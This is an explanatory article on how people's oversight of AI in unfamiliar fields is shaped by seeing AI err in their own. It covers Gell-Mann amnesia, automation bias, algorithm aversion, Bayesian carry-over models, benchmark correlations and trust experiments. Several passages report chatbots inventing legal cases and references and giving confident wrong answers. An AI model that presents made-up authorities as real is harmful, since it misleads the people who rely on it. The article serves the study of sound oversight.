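# How seeing AI make mistakes in one's own field affects oversight of AI in other fields

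## The question and the terms it needs

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person checks what an AI system produces or does and has the power to accept, correct or stop it. Overseers seldom know every field they oversee. Someone who can tell right output from wrong unaided in her own field will often have to judge AI work in a field where she cannot, usually after seeing AI make mistakes in her own. Seeing those mistakes may lead her to trust AI in other fields too little, too much or about the right amount. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied parts of this problem, mostly by showing people an error and then measuring what they believe or do next.

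Suppose a tax lawyer asks a chatbot whether a client may deduct a certain loss. The chatbot cites a rule she has never heard of in twenty years of practice, so she looks it up and finds that it does not exist. A month later she joins the board of her local hospital, where the management wants to introduce an AI triage tool that reads the notes and vital signs of patients arriving at the emergency department and ranks them by urgency. The board must decide how closely staff should check the rankings. A nurse could review all of them, a sample, or only those that lead to complaints. More checking would catch more wrong rankings but take more of the nurses' time. The lawyer cannot read an electrocardiogram, and all she knows about AI at first hand is that a chatbot once gave her a convincing tax rule that did not exist.

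The lawyer is fictional, but both parts of her story happen in real life. In *Clinco*, a 2026 decision of the United States Tax Court, a taxpayer's attorney argued that a tax notice was invalid because nobody had signed it by hand. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*, he cited four cases to support this argument, and the judge concluded that a language model had probably invented three of them. One citation was to page 132 of a volume of the court's reports, but that page is in the middle of a different case, about relief for innocent spouses. Anyone with the volume and some legal training can see the mistake in a minute.

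Hospital boards do have to oversee AI, and *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026) is a guide for their directors. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), suggests that health systems ask how much benefit a tool must bring, how much risk of harm is acceptable, and how anyone will notice when the tool starts to underperform. The lawyer can't look up the answers to these questions in law reports.

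### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that she will treat the triage tool as if the chatbot had never erred. This is popularly called Gell-Mann amnesia, a name that comes from *Why Speculate?*, a speech by the novelist Michael Crichton about guesswork in the news media. Crichton (2002) described a reader who opens a newspaper at an article on a subject he knows well, such as physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton himself. The reader sees that the journalist has understood nothing, sometimes to the point of swapping cause and effect. "You turn the page, and forget what you know," Crichton said, meaning that the reader goes on to read the foreign news as though it were more accurate.

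He named the effect informally and did not test it. He said he named it after Gell-Mann because the two had once discussed it, and because a famous name would make both himself and the effect seem more important. He also said at the start, mocking television pundits, that he would speak "without any factual support". The only research he mentioned near this passage was about children who take television pictures literally, which has no bearing on readers who catch an error.

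The name also implies that forgetting causes the behaviour, though it can have other causes. Crichton observed that readers keep trusting the foreign pages, judged that they should not, and called forgetting the only possible explanation. But a reader could remember the bad physics article and still trust the Middle East coverage because he assumes a better reporter wrote it.

Bloggers have since applied the idea to AI. Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, rewrites Crichton's passage to describe people who see the errors in a chatbot's answer, then open a new chat and believe the next one. Breunig, in a post of April 2025, reports that lawyers, accountants, engineers and others keep telling him that chatbots handle nearly everything but still get things wrong in the speaker's own line of work. This is the best anecdotal evidence for the prediction, but nobody checked whether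 the people he quotes trust chatbots too much on everything else. By March 2026 Rupert was calling the Gell-Mann amnesia effect of AI "a pretty well documented phenomenon", though his post quotes a definition and cites no test.

The opposite prediction is overgeneralised distrust, which Crichton's speech also describes. He thought the amnesia occurred only with the media. In ordinary life, he said, people soon discount everything they hear from someone who keeps exaggerating or lying, and courts have a maxim for this, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (untruthful in one part, untruthful in all). A lawyer would know the maxim, and if she applies it to AI, she will want a nurse to redo every ranking the triage tool makes, or will vote to keep the tool out of the building. If the tool is in fact good, that is overcorrection, meaning that reliance falls by more than the error warrants and staff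 throw out correct output along with the wrong. But the maxim is about a single witness, so applying it to the triage tool because a different AI tool made mistakes is like disbelieving one witness because another lied.

Both predictions could hold, for different people. If half the directors dismissed a chatbot's error and the other half turned against all AI, the board's average opinion of AI would fall moderately. That might look like a sensible adjustment, even though no director had made one.

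### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Saying that the lawyer trusts the tool could mean that she thinks well of it or that she lets it run unchecked. Researchers try to separate the two. *Trust* is what a person believes or feels about an AI's reliability, and experimenters usually measure it with ratings or stated probabilities. The lawyer expresses trust when she tells a fellow director that the tool probably gets nine patients in ten right. *Reliance* is what a person does, such as accepting, following or paying for the AI's output, or delegating to it. The lawyer relies on the tool when she votes to have nurses check only one ranking in twenty.

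*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people as well as machines, explains this distinction. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so it doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a person thinks little of a system but has to use it anyway. A shortage of nurses at the hospital could easily put the lawyer in that position. After her experience with the chatbot, she might rate the tool poorly but still vote for light checks. A questionnaire would then record a change that did not appear in her oversight.

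*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong. For example, the tool ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, and the nurse sends him to the waiting room. *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. For example, the tool correctly puts a feverish infant at the top of the list, and the nurse moves her down. Older writing on automation calls roughly the same two errors *misuse* and *disuse*, and Lee and See give real cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

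These definitions suit a nurse, who sees the rankings one at a time. A director never sees the rankings, so a broader definition is more useful for her. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as overreliance when a person delegates to a system that should not have the job. By this definition, the lawyer overrelies if she votes for light checks on a tool that needs heavy ones.

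The aim is *calibrated reliance*, which is high where the AI is right and low where it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis use a demanding version, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A nurse who accepts everything from a very accurate tool will get good results but fail this standard, because she accepts its errors too. The lawyer cannot meet it for individual patients, since she cannot tell a right ranking from a wrong one. She can still adjust how much she checks to how often the tool fails, and for which patients, if somebody gives her the figures.

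*Automation bias* is following a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. In early work from aviation, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised cockpits. The European Union's AI Act now uses the term too, in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The bias can produce an omission, as when a nurse does not look twice at a pale, quiet patient because the tool has raised no alert. It can also produce a commission, as when she sends a patient away on the tool's advice although his chart shows dangerously low blood pressure. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, but outside one's own field a lack of knowledge can also cause it. The lawyer could study a wrong ranking for an hour, intending to check it, and accept it because she does not know what to look for.

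*Algorithm aversion* is avoiding an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, coined the term for people's preference for human forecasters over more accurate statistical models, which they attributed mainly to seeing the model err. Later authors use it more loosely. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) applies it to any tendency, conscious or not, to resist algorithms that outperform human judgment, whether or not the person has watched one fail, and its counterpart there is "algorithm appreciation". The lawyer shows algorithm aversion if she votes for nurses alone after the hospital's audit finds that the tool misses fewer emergencies than they do. If the audit found the nurses better, the same vote would be sensible. Rejecting a correct output is enough for underreliance, but identifying aversion requires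 comparing the algorithm with whatever would do the job instead, and a director who has never seen the nurses' error rate cannot make that comparison.

### Three meanings of "elsewhere"

People who ask whether an error in one place affects trust elsewhere may have quite different places in mind, and studies often mix them.

The simplest case is the same system on another task, as when the lawyer asks the chatbot that invented the rule to translate a letter or explain her mother's prescription. The second is a different system on the same task, as when she takes the tax question to a competitor's chatbot. The third is a different system in another field, which is the case she faces with the hospital board. A different company built the triage tool for a different purpose, she does not know the field in which she would be judging it, and all it clearly shares with the chatbot is the label "AI".

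Most experiments on *carry-over*, the effect of performance seen in one place on trust or reliance in another, test either the same system on another task or another system on the same task. The second kind includes work on *algorithmic transference*, the finding that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. The lawyer's situation changes both the system and the task, so the evidence about it is mostly indirect. Crichton's example doesn't match it either, because his reader changes the subject but keeps the same newspaper. Nielsen's chatbot user may keep both the same chatbot and the same subject.

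Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the system as a whole. The lawyer might conclude that this chatbot invents authorities when she asks about obscure tax rules, that the chatbot is unreliable, or that AI is unreliable. All three conclusions fit the one error she saw. The narrowest has no bearing on a triage tool, but if she draws the broadest, she will judge the tool unreliable before the board has looked at any figures.

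### Three ways of witnessing an error

In *Clinco*, people also learned of the same mistake in different ways. Government lawyers looked for the cases in the reports and found that they were not there. The taxpayer's attorney learned of it from the government's answering brief, but failed to correct the record and repeated one of the invented citations in a later filing. Readers of the Journal of Accountancy learned of it from an article.

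A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a legal rule learns that it can invent rules and that she can spot them. Her ability to spot them won't help her in an emergency department, but knowing she has it may well make her feel safer there. If a colleague had pointed out the error, she would have learned that the chatbot can fool her. Reading about an error teaches her less about both the chatbot and herself. Reporters seldom mention how many answers were right, and editors choose the mistakes that make good stories. Second-hand knowledge can still matter a good deal. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust before a person has any direct contact with a system.

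In experiments, the experimenter often reveals the error. Participants make or see a judgment and then receive *ground-truth feedback*, meaning they learn the right answer. The method is convenient because it works with people who know nothing about the task. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 used novices. The lawyer used her own knowledge to catch the chatbot's mistake, which few novices could have done. At the hospital she will be the novice, and she will learn of any mistake the triage tool makes from a nurse's report or a summary in the board papers.

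## What an error in one field should change in another, in theory

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging whether the lawyer carries over too much or too little from one field to another. Under the rule, she starts with a probability for each possible state of affairs, then raises the probability of those that made the evidence likely and lowers the rest.

### Updating an error rate

The lawyer has only a rough idea of the chatbot's error rate on tax questions. The beta-binomial model represents that idea as imaginary past experience of *a* errors and *b* correct answers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls these numbers pseudocounts. Her estimate of the error rate is a / (a + b). If she then sees *k* errors in *n* real tax answers, she adds the real counts to the imaginary ones, and her estimate becomes (a + k) /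 (a + b + n).

The addition follows from Bayes' rule. A beta distribution describes her uncertainty about the true error rate *p* by giving each value a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). By the binomial formula, the chance of *k* errors in *n* answers is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents, so the result is another beta distribution with a + k errors and b + n − k correct answers.

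Suppose she begins with one imaginary error and nine imaginary correct answers, an estimate of 10%. If she asks the chatbot ten tax questions and finds two errors, her estimate should rise to 3/20, or 15%. If she had started with ten errors and ninety correct answers, also 10%, the same result should raise it only to 12/110, or about 11%. Both reactions are rational, so an experimenter who sees one person react more strongly than another cannot tell which is overreacting without knowing how much experience each felt she already had. Biswas and colleagues estimate this by asking people what they would expect if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. In the model, the gap between the two replies is 1 / (a + b + 1), so a gap of about nine percentage points implies ten imaginary answers.

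When errors are rare, an error should also change an estimate more than a success does. If the lawyer has seen one error in ten answers, another error should raise the lawyer's estimate of the error rate from 10% to 18%, while another correct answer should lower it only to 9%. So a sharp fall in trust after one mistake, followed by a slow recovery, is not in itself irrational.

### Carrying the estimate to another field

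So far the model has a single error rate, which has no bearing on the triage tool unless the lawyer believes the two systems' error rates are connected. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe a similar step within one system, where a person sees how it answers one question and changes her belief about whether it will get another right. They point out that this can be ordinary Bayesian updating, provided she already had beliefs about the two questions jointly.

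A simple way to represent joint beliefs is to suppose that AI systems come in two types. A *sound* system errs in 5% of cases and a *shaky* one in 20%. Before her test, the lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is shaky, so she expects an error rate of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

She then finds two errors in ten answers. A shaky system produces exactly two errors in ten about 30.2% of the time, and a sound one about 7.5% of the time. Weighting these by her starting probabilities gives 0.3 × 30.2 = 9.06 for shaky and 0.7 × 7.5 = 5.25 for sound. The chance that the chatbot is shaky is therefore 9.06 / (9.06 + 5.25), or about 63%. If she had found only one error, the chance would have fallen slightly, from 30% to 27%, because a sound system produces that result a little more often than a shaky one. So whether an error should lower her trust in a system depends on how many errors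 she should have expected.

Her estimate for the triage tool also depends on *r*, the probability that whatever made the chatbot sound or shaky also gave the triage tool the same type. With probability 1 − *r*, the tool's type is independent of the chatbot's, and her original 30% applies. The chance that the tool is shaky is then *r* × 63% + (1 − *r*) × 30%.

| Link between the fields (r) | Chance the triage tool is shaky | Expected error rate |
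|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 63% | 14.5% |

In this model, when the expected error rate in one's own field rises, the expected rate in the other field rises by *r* times as much. Researchers can therefore measure carry-over by dividing the second rise by the first. If the lawyer's estimate for the chatbot goes up by five points and her estimate for the triage tool by four, she is acting as if *r* were 0.8, and researchers can ask whether that value is reasonable.

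### When checking pays

A changed estimate matters to the hospital only if it changes what the board should do. Suppose that checking a ranking takes one unit of nurses' time, that a wrong ranking that slips through loses ten units, and that a check always catches a wrong ranking. An unchecked ranking loses, on average, ten units times the error rate, so checking saves time when the error rate is above 10%.

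At *r* = 0, the expected error rate is 9.5% and the board should leave the rankings unchecked. The rate passes 10% once *r* exceeds about 0.1. Even a weak link between tax answers and triage rankings can therefore reverse the decision, and in that case a director who dismissed her tax experience as irrelevant would vote the wrong way.

The link matters so much here because 9.5% happens to be just below the 10% threshold. If a missed error did twenty units of harm, the threshold would be 5% and checking would be worthwhile at every value of *r*, while at five units the threshold would be 20% and checking would never be worthwhile. With these error rates, the lawyer's experience can change the decision only when a missed error is between about 7 and 10.5 times as bad as the burden of a check. A missed heart attack is surely far worse than that, so the board should have someone check for them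 regardless of how the chatbot handled a tax rule. The range also depends on how good the checks are. If a nurse catches only half of the wrong rankings, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%, and her time would be better spent elsewhere.

### How closely AI performance in different fields is linked

Nobody can look up *r* for a chatbot and a triage tool, so the nearest available evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. If models that do badly at law also tend to do badly at medicine, a model's bad result in law is evidence that it will do badly at medicine too. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when the scores in two subjects rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

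Language models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) correlated the scores of 4,272 models for every pair of subjects in a 56-subject multiple-choice exam. The median correlation was 0.916 and the lowest was 0.489. They also estimated each model's general ability, and ranking the models by professional law or by clinical knowledge gave almost the same order as ranking them by general ability. Their method pulls subject scores towards a common score, which makes these rankings more alike, but the median of 0.916 comes from the raw scores. Mathematics was the main exception, with a correlation of only 0.442 between the college mathematics ranking and the general one. So a tax lawyer has better grounds than a mathematician for applying her opinion of a model to medicine.

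Studies with other tests and models also find a strong common factor. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results, according to a review of their work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the correlations vary even within one profession. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), models' scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology, and lung and critical care medicine correlate above 0.9, while scores in pathology and radiation oncology correlate less strongly with the rest.

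These figures probably overstate what the lawyer can learn from her chatbot. About 98% of the models that Xie and colleagues analysed were community-made variants of a fairly small set of originals, and half of those with a recorded size had around seven billion parameters, which is small. A sample that mixes weak and strong models will also show high correlations between almost any two subjects, because the weak models do badly across subjects. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such numbers, so the correlation is probably lower among the current chatbots a lawyer would choose between.

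Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models of roughly the same age on tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The average correlation between tests was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 for those released in the next six months and 0.43 for those released from September 2024 through 2025. The decline could mean that models are becoming more specialised. But the last figure is based on four models, and correlations also shrink when the best models all score near the top of a test, because their scores then differ little.

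The lawyer's chatbot invented a rule when it could have declined to answer. That fault seems less tied to general ability than test scores are. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions from six domains and told them to answer only when confident. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, 39% each, but on the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, against 64% for Grok 4. Some models with strong general scores did badly on a combined measure that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law and Grok 4 in health. This difference between fields proves little by itself, since two closely matched models can swap places even when scores correlate strongly. The weak relation between general ability and invention is better evidence that an invented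 tax rule should change expectations of AI in other fields less than a low exam score would.

What an error in one field implies about another also depends on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so a model that is weak at tax law is probably weak at much else. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark results would look much the same either way. But in a contingent world, if the developer had neglected the lawyer's field, the lawyer could infer little from an error there about a field in which the developer had invested heavily. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent view in a smaller pattern it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's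 Claude models did better on tasks that require acting over many steps, and worse on mathematics and vision, than their general scores would predict.

### Uneven performance within one system

A system can make errors more often in one field than in another even when the correlation between the fields is high. If every model got twice as many questions wrong in medicine as in law, the correlation could still be perfect. A lawyer judging from the models' errors in law would know which models were better at medicine but would badly underestimate how often all of them failed at it.

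AI agents' success rates can differ sharply between types of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, estimates how often the agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for August to mid-October 2026 as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The researchers chose which jobs to hand over, so the figures don't come from a matched test. Still, a manager who had watched agents monitor training runs and assumed they would fail equally often at writing the code for serving models would expect a failure rate of 21%, when the estimated rate is 75%.

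The rate of invented references also varies by field. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, found that 26.6% of the references they supplied in AI and language research were fabricated, compared with 39.4% in biomedicine and 50.1% in structural engineering. It attributes the difference to models having seen far more freely available text about AI than about structural engineering. A computer scientist who checks references in her own subject would then expect too few fabrications in the other two fields.

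In the worked example, the lawyer assumed that sound systems err as often in triage as in tax, and that shaky ones do too. Suppose instead that triage is twice as hard, and the error rates double to 10% and 40%. With no link between the fields (r = 0), the expected error rate is then 19%, up from 9.5%. This increase of 9.5 points is larger than the five points added by moving from no link to a complete one in the original example. The lawyer would do better to ask how often triage tools go wrong in general before asking how much the chatbot's mistakes should count.

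A more capable model can be worse to use if its abilities are uneven. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all her calculus problems, and she will then get more wrong answers than she would from the first model, which she would trust only with arithmetic. Her inference is reasonable, because people who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus.

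When the system is the same and the fields are mostly verbal, a value of *r* well above 0.1 is easy to defend, and values from 0.4 to 0.9 fit at least some of the evidence. This makes it hard to accept the benchmark Biswas and colleagues use in their experiment, which is that the rational amount of carry-over between tasks of one system is zero. The case for zero is much stronger when the system changes too, because all the correlations above compare a model's scores in one subject with the same model's scores in another, and none links a chatbot to another company's triage tool. If the tool runs on the same language model as the chatbot, the lawyer should care a good deal about the two errors she saw. Otherwise, she has little reason to change her earlier view of triage tools much.

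### Errors people see and errors they miss

The Bayesian sums assume that the lawyer has a fair sample and can recognise every error in it. Neither assumption is likely to hold.

People tend to check and remember answers that look wrong. She looked up the chatbot's rule because she had never heard of it in twenty years. Suppose the ten answers she remembers are the ones that struck her as odd, and that thirty others were correct and left no impression. The full record is then two errors in forty answers. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that the chatbot is shaky is about 1% instead of 63%. She could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be far off, because she counted the errors but left out most of the correct answers.

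Selection for errors is even stronger in news reports. If a thousand lawyers use a chatbot, some will catch it inventing cases whether it is sound or shaky, and a journalist will find one of those lawyers. With just a hundred answers, the chance of at least one error is 99.4% for a sound system and practically 100% for a shaky one. Learning that at least one error occurred should therefore raise the lawyer's estimate of the chance that the system is shaky only from 30% to 30.1%. A report is more informative if it includes the number of answers, or if a sound system would almost never make that kind of error.

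In the other field the bias runs the opposite way, because unnoticed errors look like correct answers. Suppose the lawyer asks the chatbot twenty medical questions and can spot one medical error in four. If the chatbot is shaky, it will get 20% of the answers wrong, but she will notice errors in only 5%, which is the error rate she expects from a sound system. Suppose she notices one error. If she makes the natural assumption that the other nineteen answers are correct, her estimate of the chance that the chatbot is shaky in medicine falls from 30% to 6%. If she allows for the errors she would have missed, it rises to 45%, so the experience should make her more worried.

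If she could not spot any medical errors, seeing none would not be evidence that the system is reliable, because she would also see none from an unreliable system.

The pattern that Crichton called amnesia has another possible explanation. A reader may go through fifty foreign reports without noticing a mistake and conclude that the foreign desk is better, treating his failure to find errors as evidence that there were none. Experiments that tell participants the right answer remove this problem, so they are a poor guide to what people do when nobody tells them.

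### Better judgment and more rejection

Suppose a nurse reviews the triage tool's rankings and, after seeing it miss a heart attack, begins to reject more of them. She may have learned to recognize its mistakes, or she may simply have become stricter. In signal detection theory, the first is a change in *sensitivity*, her ability to tell wrong output from right, and the second is a change in *criterion*, how much suspicion it takes before she rejects something.

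The table shows her decisions on 100 rankings, 20 of which are wrong, before she saw the error and in two possible cases afterwards.

| | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Right, accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 10 | 10 | 8 | 72 | 1.28 |
| After, if only her criterion changed | 18 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 1.28 |
| After, if her sensitivity improved | 18 | 2 | 8 | 72 | 2.56 |

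The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts the shares of wrong and right outputs she rejects to positions on the normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Before the error, the shares are 50% and 10%, which correspond to 0 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.28. If only the criterion changes, they become 90% and 50%, or 1.28 and 0, so d′ is still 1.28. She catches eight more errors but also rejects 32 more correct rankings. If her sensitivity improves instead, she catches the same eight without rejecting any more correct rankings.

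If the nurse were tested only on wrong rankings, she would reject 18 out of 20 in both cases and appear to do equally well. To tell the cases apart, a study also has to include correct output and count how much of it people reject.

Whether a stricter criterion is an overcorrection depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose each rejection counts as a loss of one unit, because a doctor has to reassess the patient, and each wrong ranking the nurse accepts counts as a loss of ten. This tool is wrong 20% of the time. Before the error, the nurse's 18 rejections and ten missed errors per hundred rankings added up to a loss of 118 units. Her stricter criterion reduces that to 78, so she was right to become suspicious. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, the same change would raise the average loss from 37 units to 57 and would be an overcorrection.

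The lawyer's experience with tax doesn't help her, as a member of the hospital board, tell right triage rankings from wrong ones. If she chose which rankings to reject herself, she would reject about the same proportion of each, so her sensitivity (d′) would be close to zero.

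## Experiments on trust after an AI errs at the task in hand

The lawyer may distrust AI too much at the hospital because she had already overreacted to the chatbot's mistakes. Experimenters can study such overreaction separately by showing people a system's errors at one task and then asking whether they will use the same system for the same task. Past performance is directly relevant to that choice, so any overreaction can't come from misjudging how two fields are related.

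### The 2015 forecasting experiments

Most later research on algorithm aversion starts from five studies that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. About 2,400 people took part, and the algorithm was a statistical model, not AI in today's sense. In three of the studies, participants forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from application data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers, using figures such as population and the number of major airports. The researchers built a model for each task from past data, and it forecast better than the participants in all five studies.

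In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, and went on to forecast all ten. Each forecast that counted toward their pay earned $1 if it was within five percentiles of the true result.

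Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it much less often than those who had not. In an online review of their paper, Daniel Kluver puts the share choosing the model at roughly 60–70% among people who had not seen its forecasts and 20–40% among those who had. Those figures fit the first study best, and the fall was smaller in the others.

| Task (study) | Human alternative | Average error, model and human | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
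|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students (1) | Oneself | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 41 points | 33 points |
| Business students (4) | Another participant | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 23 points | 16 points |
| Airline passengers (3a) | Oneself | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | 13 points | 10 points |
| Airline passengers (3b) | Oneself | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | 16 points | 12 points |

The last two columns compare people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. These figures are estimates from the significance tests that Dietvorst and colleagues report. The 10-point fall could easily be due to chance.

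Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better. That gave them no reason to avoid the model, but in three of the four studies in the table, people who had seen the model do better still chose it significantly less often than people who knew nothing about its record.

Seeing a human forecaster make errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human, even though the human's errors were larger than the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it forecast and 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts stayed close to 2.6 whatever they had seen. Even people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human, especially after seeing the model forecast.

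Everyone who saw the model perform saw it err, and no group watched a flawless one, so these studies cannot separate the effect of its errors from that of becoming familiar with it. The researchers had also found weaker results in some similar studies before the first airline study, so they repeated it with about a thousand people, and the result held. The errors were also a matter of degree. A forecast that is 20 percentiles off is ordinary in this task, unlike an invented tax rule or the confidently wrong answers in later betting experiments.

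### Why people abandon a machine that errs

People may lose trust in an AI that errs because they expect machines to be perfect, so any mistake shocks them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites research in which people thought algorithms performed almost perfectly, and other research in which people quickly lost trust after even a minor error.

The 2015 studies support only part of this. In the larger airline study, people who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could manage six. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves, when people managed about two. They greatly overestimated both, so high expectations alone do not explain why people lost faith in the model but not in themselves. In the other airline study, people rated the model's performance against their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Those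 who had watched it gave an average of about 3, which doesn't suggest much disappointment.

Dietvorst and colleagues also tested a variant of the explanation, that people choose the human because they think only a human might get a forecast exactly right. In every group surveyed, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In the larger airline study, among participants who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

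#### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

People may forgive a human forecaster's mistake because they expect the forecaster to learn from it. Participants in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues rated the model better at weighing information consistently, but the human better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested whether people still penalise an algorithm for its errors when they see it improve. They asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and to estimate the number of calls on a given day from facts such as the weekday, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. Participants made eight practice estimates, then a ninth for a bonus. On the ninth, they gave a first estimate, saw an adviser's and could then revise their own. The adviser was either an "industry expert" or "prediction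 software".

The researchers measured reliance as the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves her estimate towards the advice, divided by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. If her first estimate is 5,000 calls, the advice is 6,000 and her final estimate is 5,400, the weight is 400 / 1,000, or 40%.

Some participants first encountered the adviser in the ninth round. Others saw its estimates and the true number of calls in all eight practice rounds. For some of this second group, the adviser's error stayed at around 5.5%, and for the rest it fell steadily from 12% to 4.5%.

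| Experience with the adviser | Weight on the human expert | Weight on the software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight rounds without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight rounds with improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Seeing steady, modest errors nearly halved the weight people gave the software but did not reduce the weight they gave the human expert. Software that improved kept most of its influence, even though its average error over the eight rounds was larger (6.3%) than that of the software that did not improve (5.5%).

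People gave more weight to the improving software but not to the improving human. This supports the explanation that people doubt a machine's ability to learn and change their minds when they see it happen. If they had simply been responding to good recent estimates, the improving human should have gained weight too. The evidence is not strong, however, because the averages vary a lot from person to person and the gap between the human and the software after eight rounds without improvement was only marginally significant.

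Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, found something similar in experiments with 905 people. Participants preferred humans to AI by a smaller margin when both had improved over time, in tattoo design, law, logistics and sales. The lawyer, though, is unlikely to see her chatbot improve. If it invents a rule, she may stop asking it about tax before its developer fixes the fault.

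#### The penalty for being unconventional

Another possibility is that people judge errors more harshly when they come from an unconventional method, in which case algorithms would be judged more harshly mainly because they are new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, which reports two studies with 1,199 people in total.

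In the first study, participants read about a college that screened applications with either human officers or an algorithm. The story presented one of these as the usual method, in use for ten years, standard at 85% of comparable institutions and essential to the system. Participants then read about a test in which either the officer or the algorithm searched 100 old applications for the 30 students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. For some participants the method that failed was the usual one, and for others it was the alternative. The second study used the same design for quality control of loudspeakers, and 12 of 30 faulty ones were missed.

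| Usual method | Recommended the human who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|
| College: human | 55% | 11% |
| College: algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers: human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers: algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the convention was to use a human, participants were far more willing to recommend a human who had erred than an algorithm that had made the same errors. When the convention was to use an algorithm, they showed no such preference in the college story and favored the algorithm in the loudspeaker story. The convention had less effect on how serious they thought the mistakes were. In the college story, they rated the algorithm's errors as worse than the human's by 0.78 points on a six-point scale when humans were the convention, and by 0.31 points when algorithms were.

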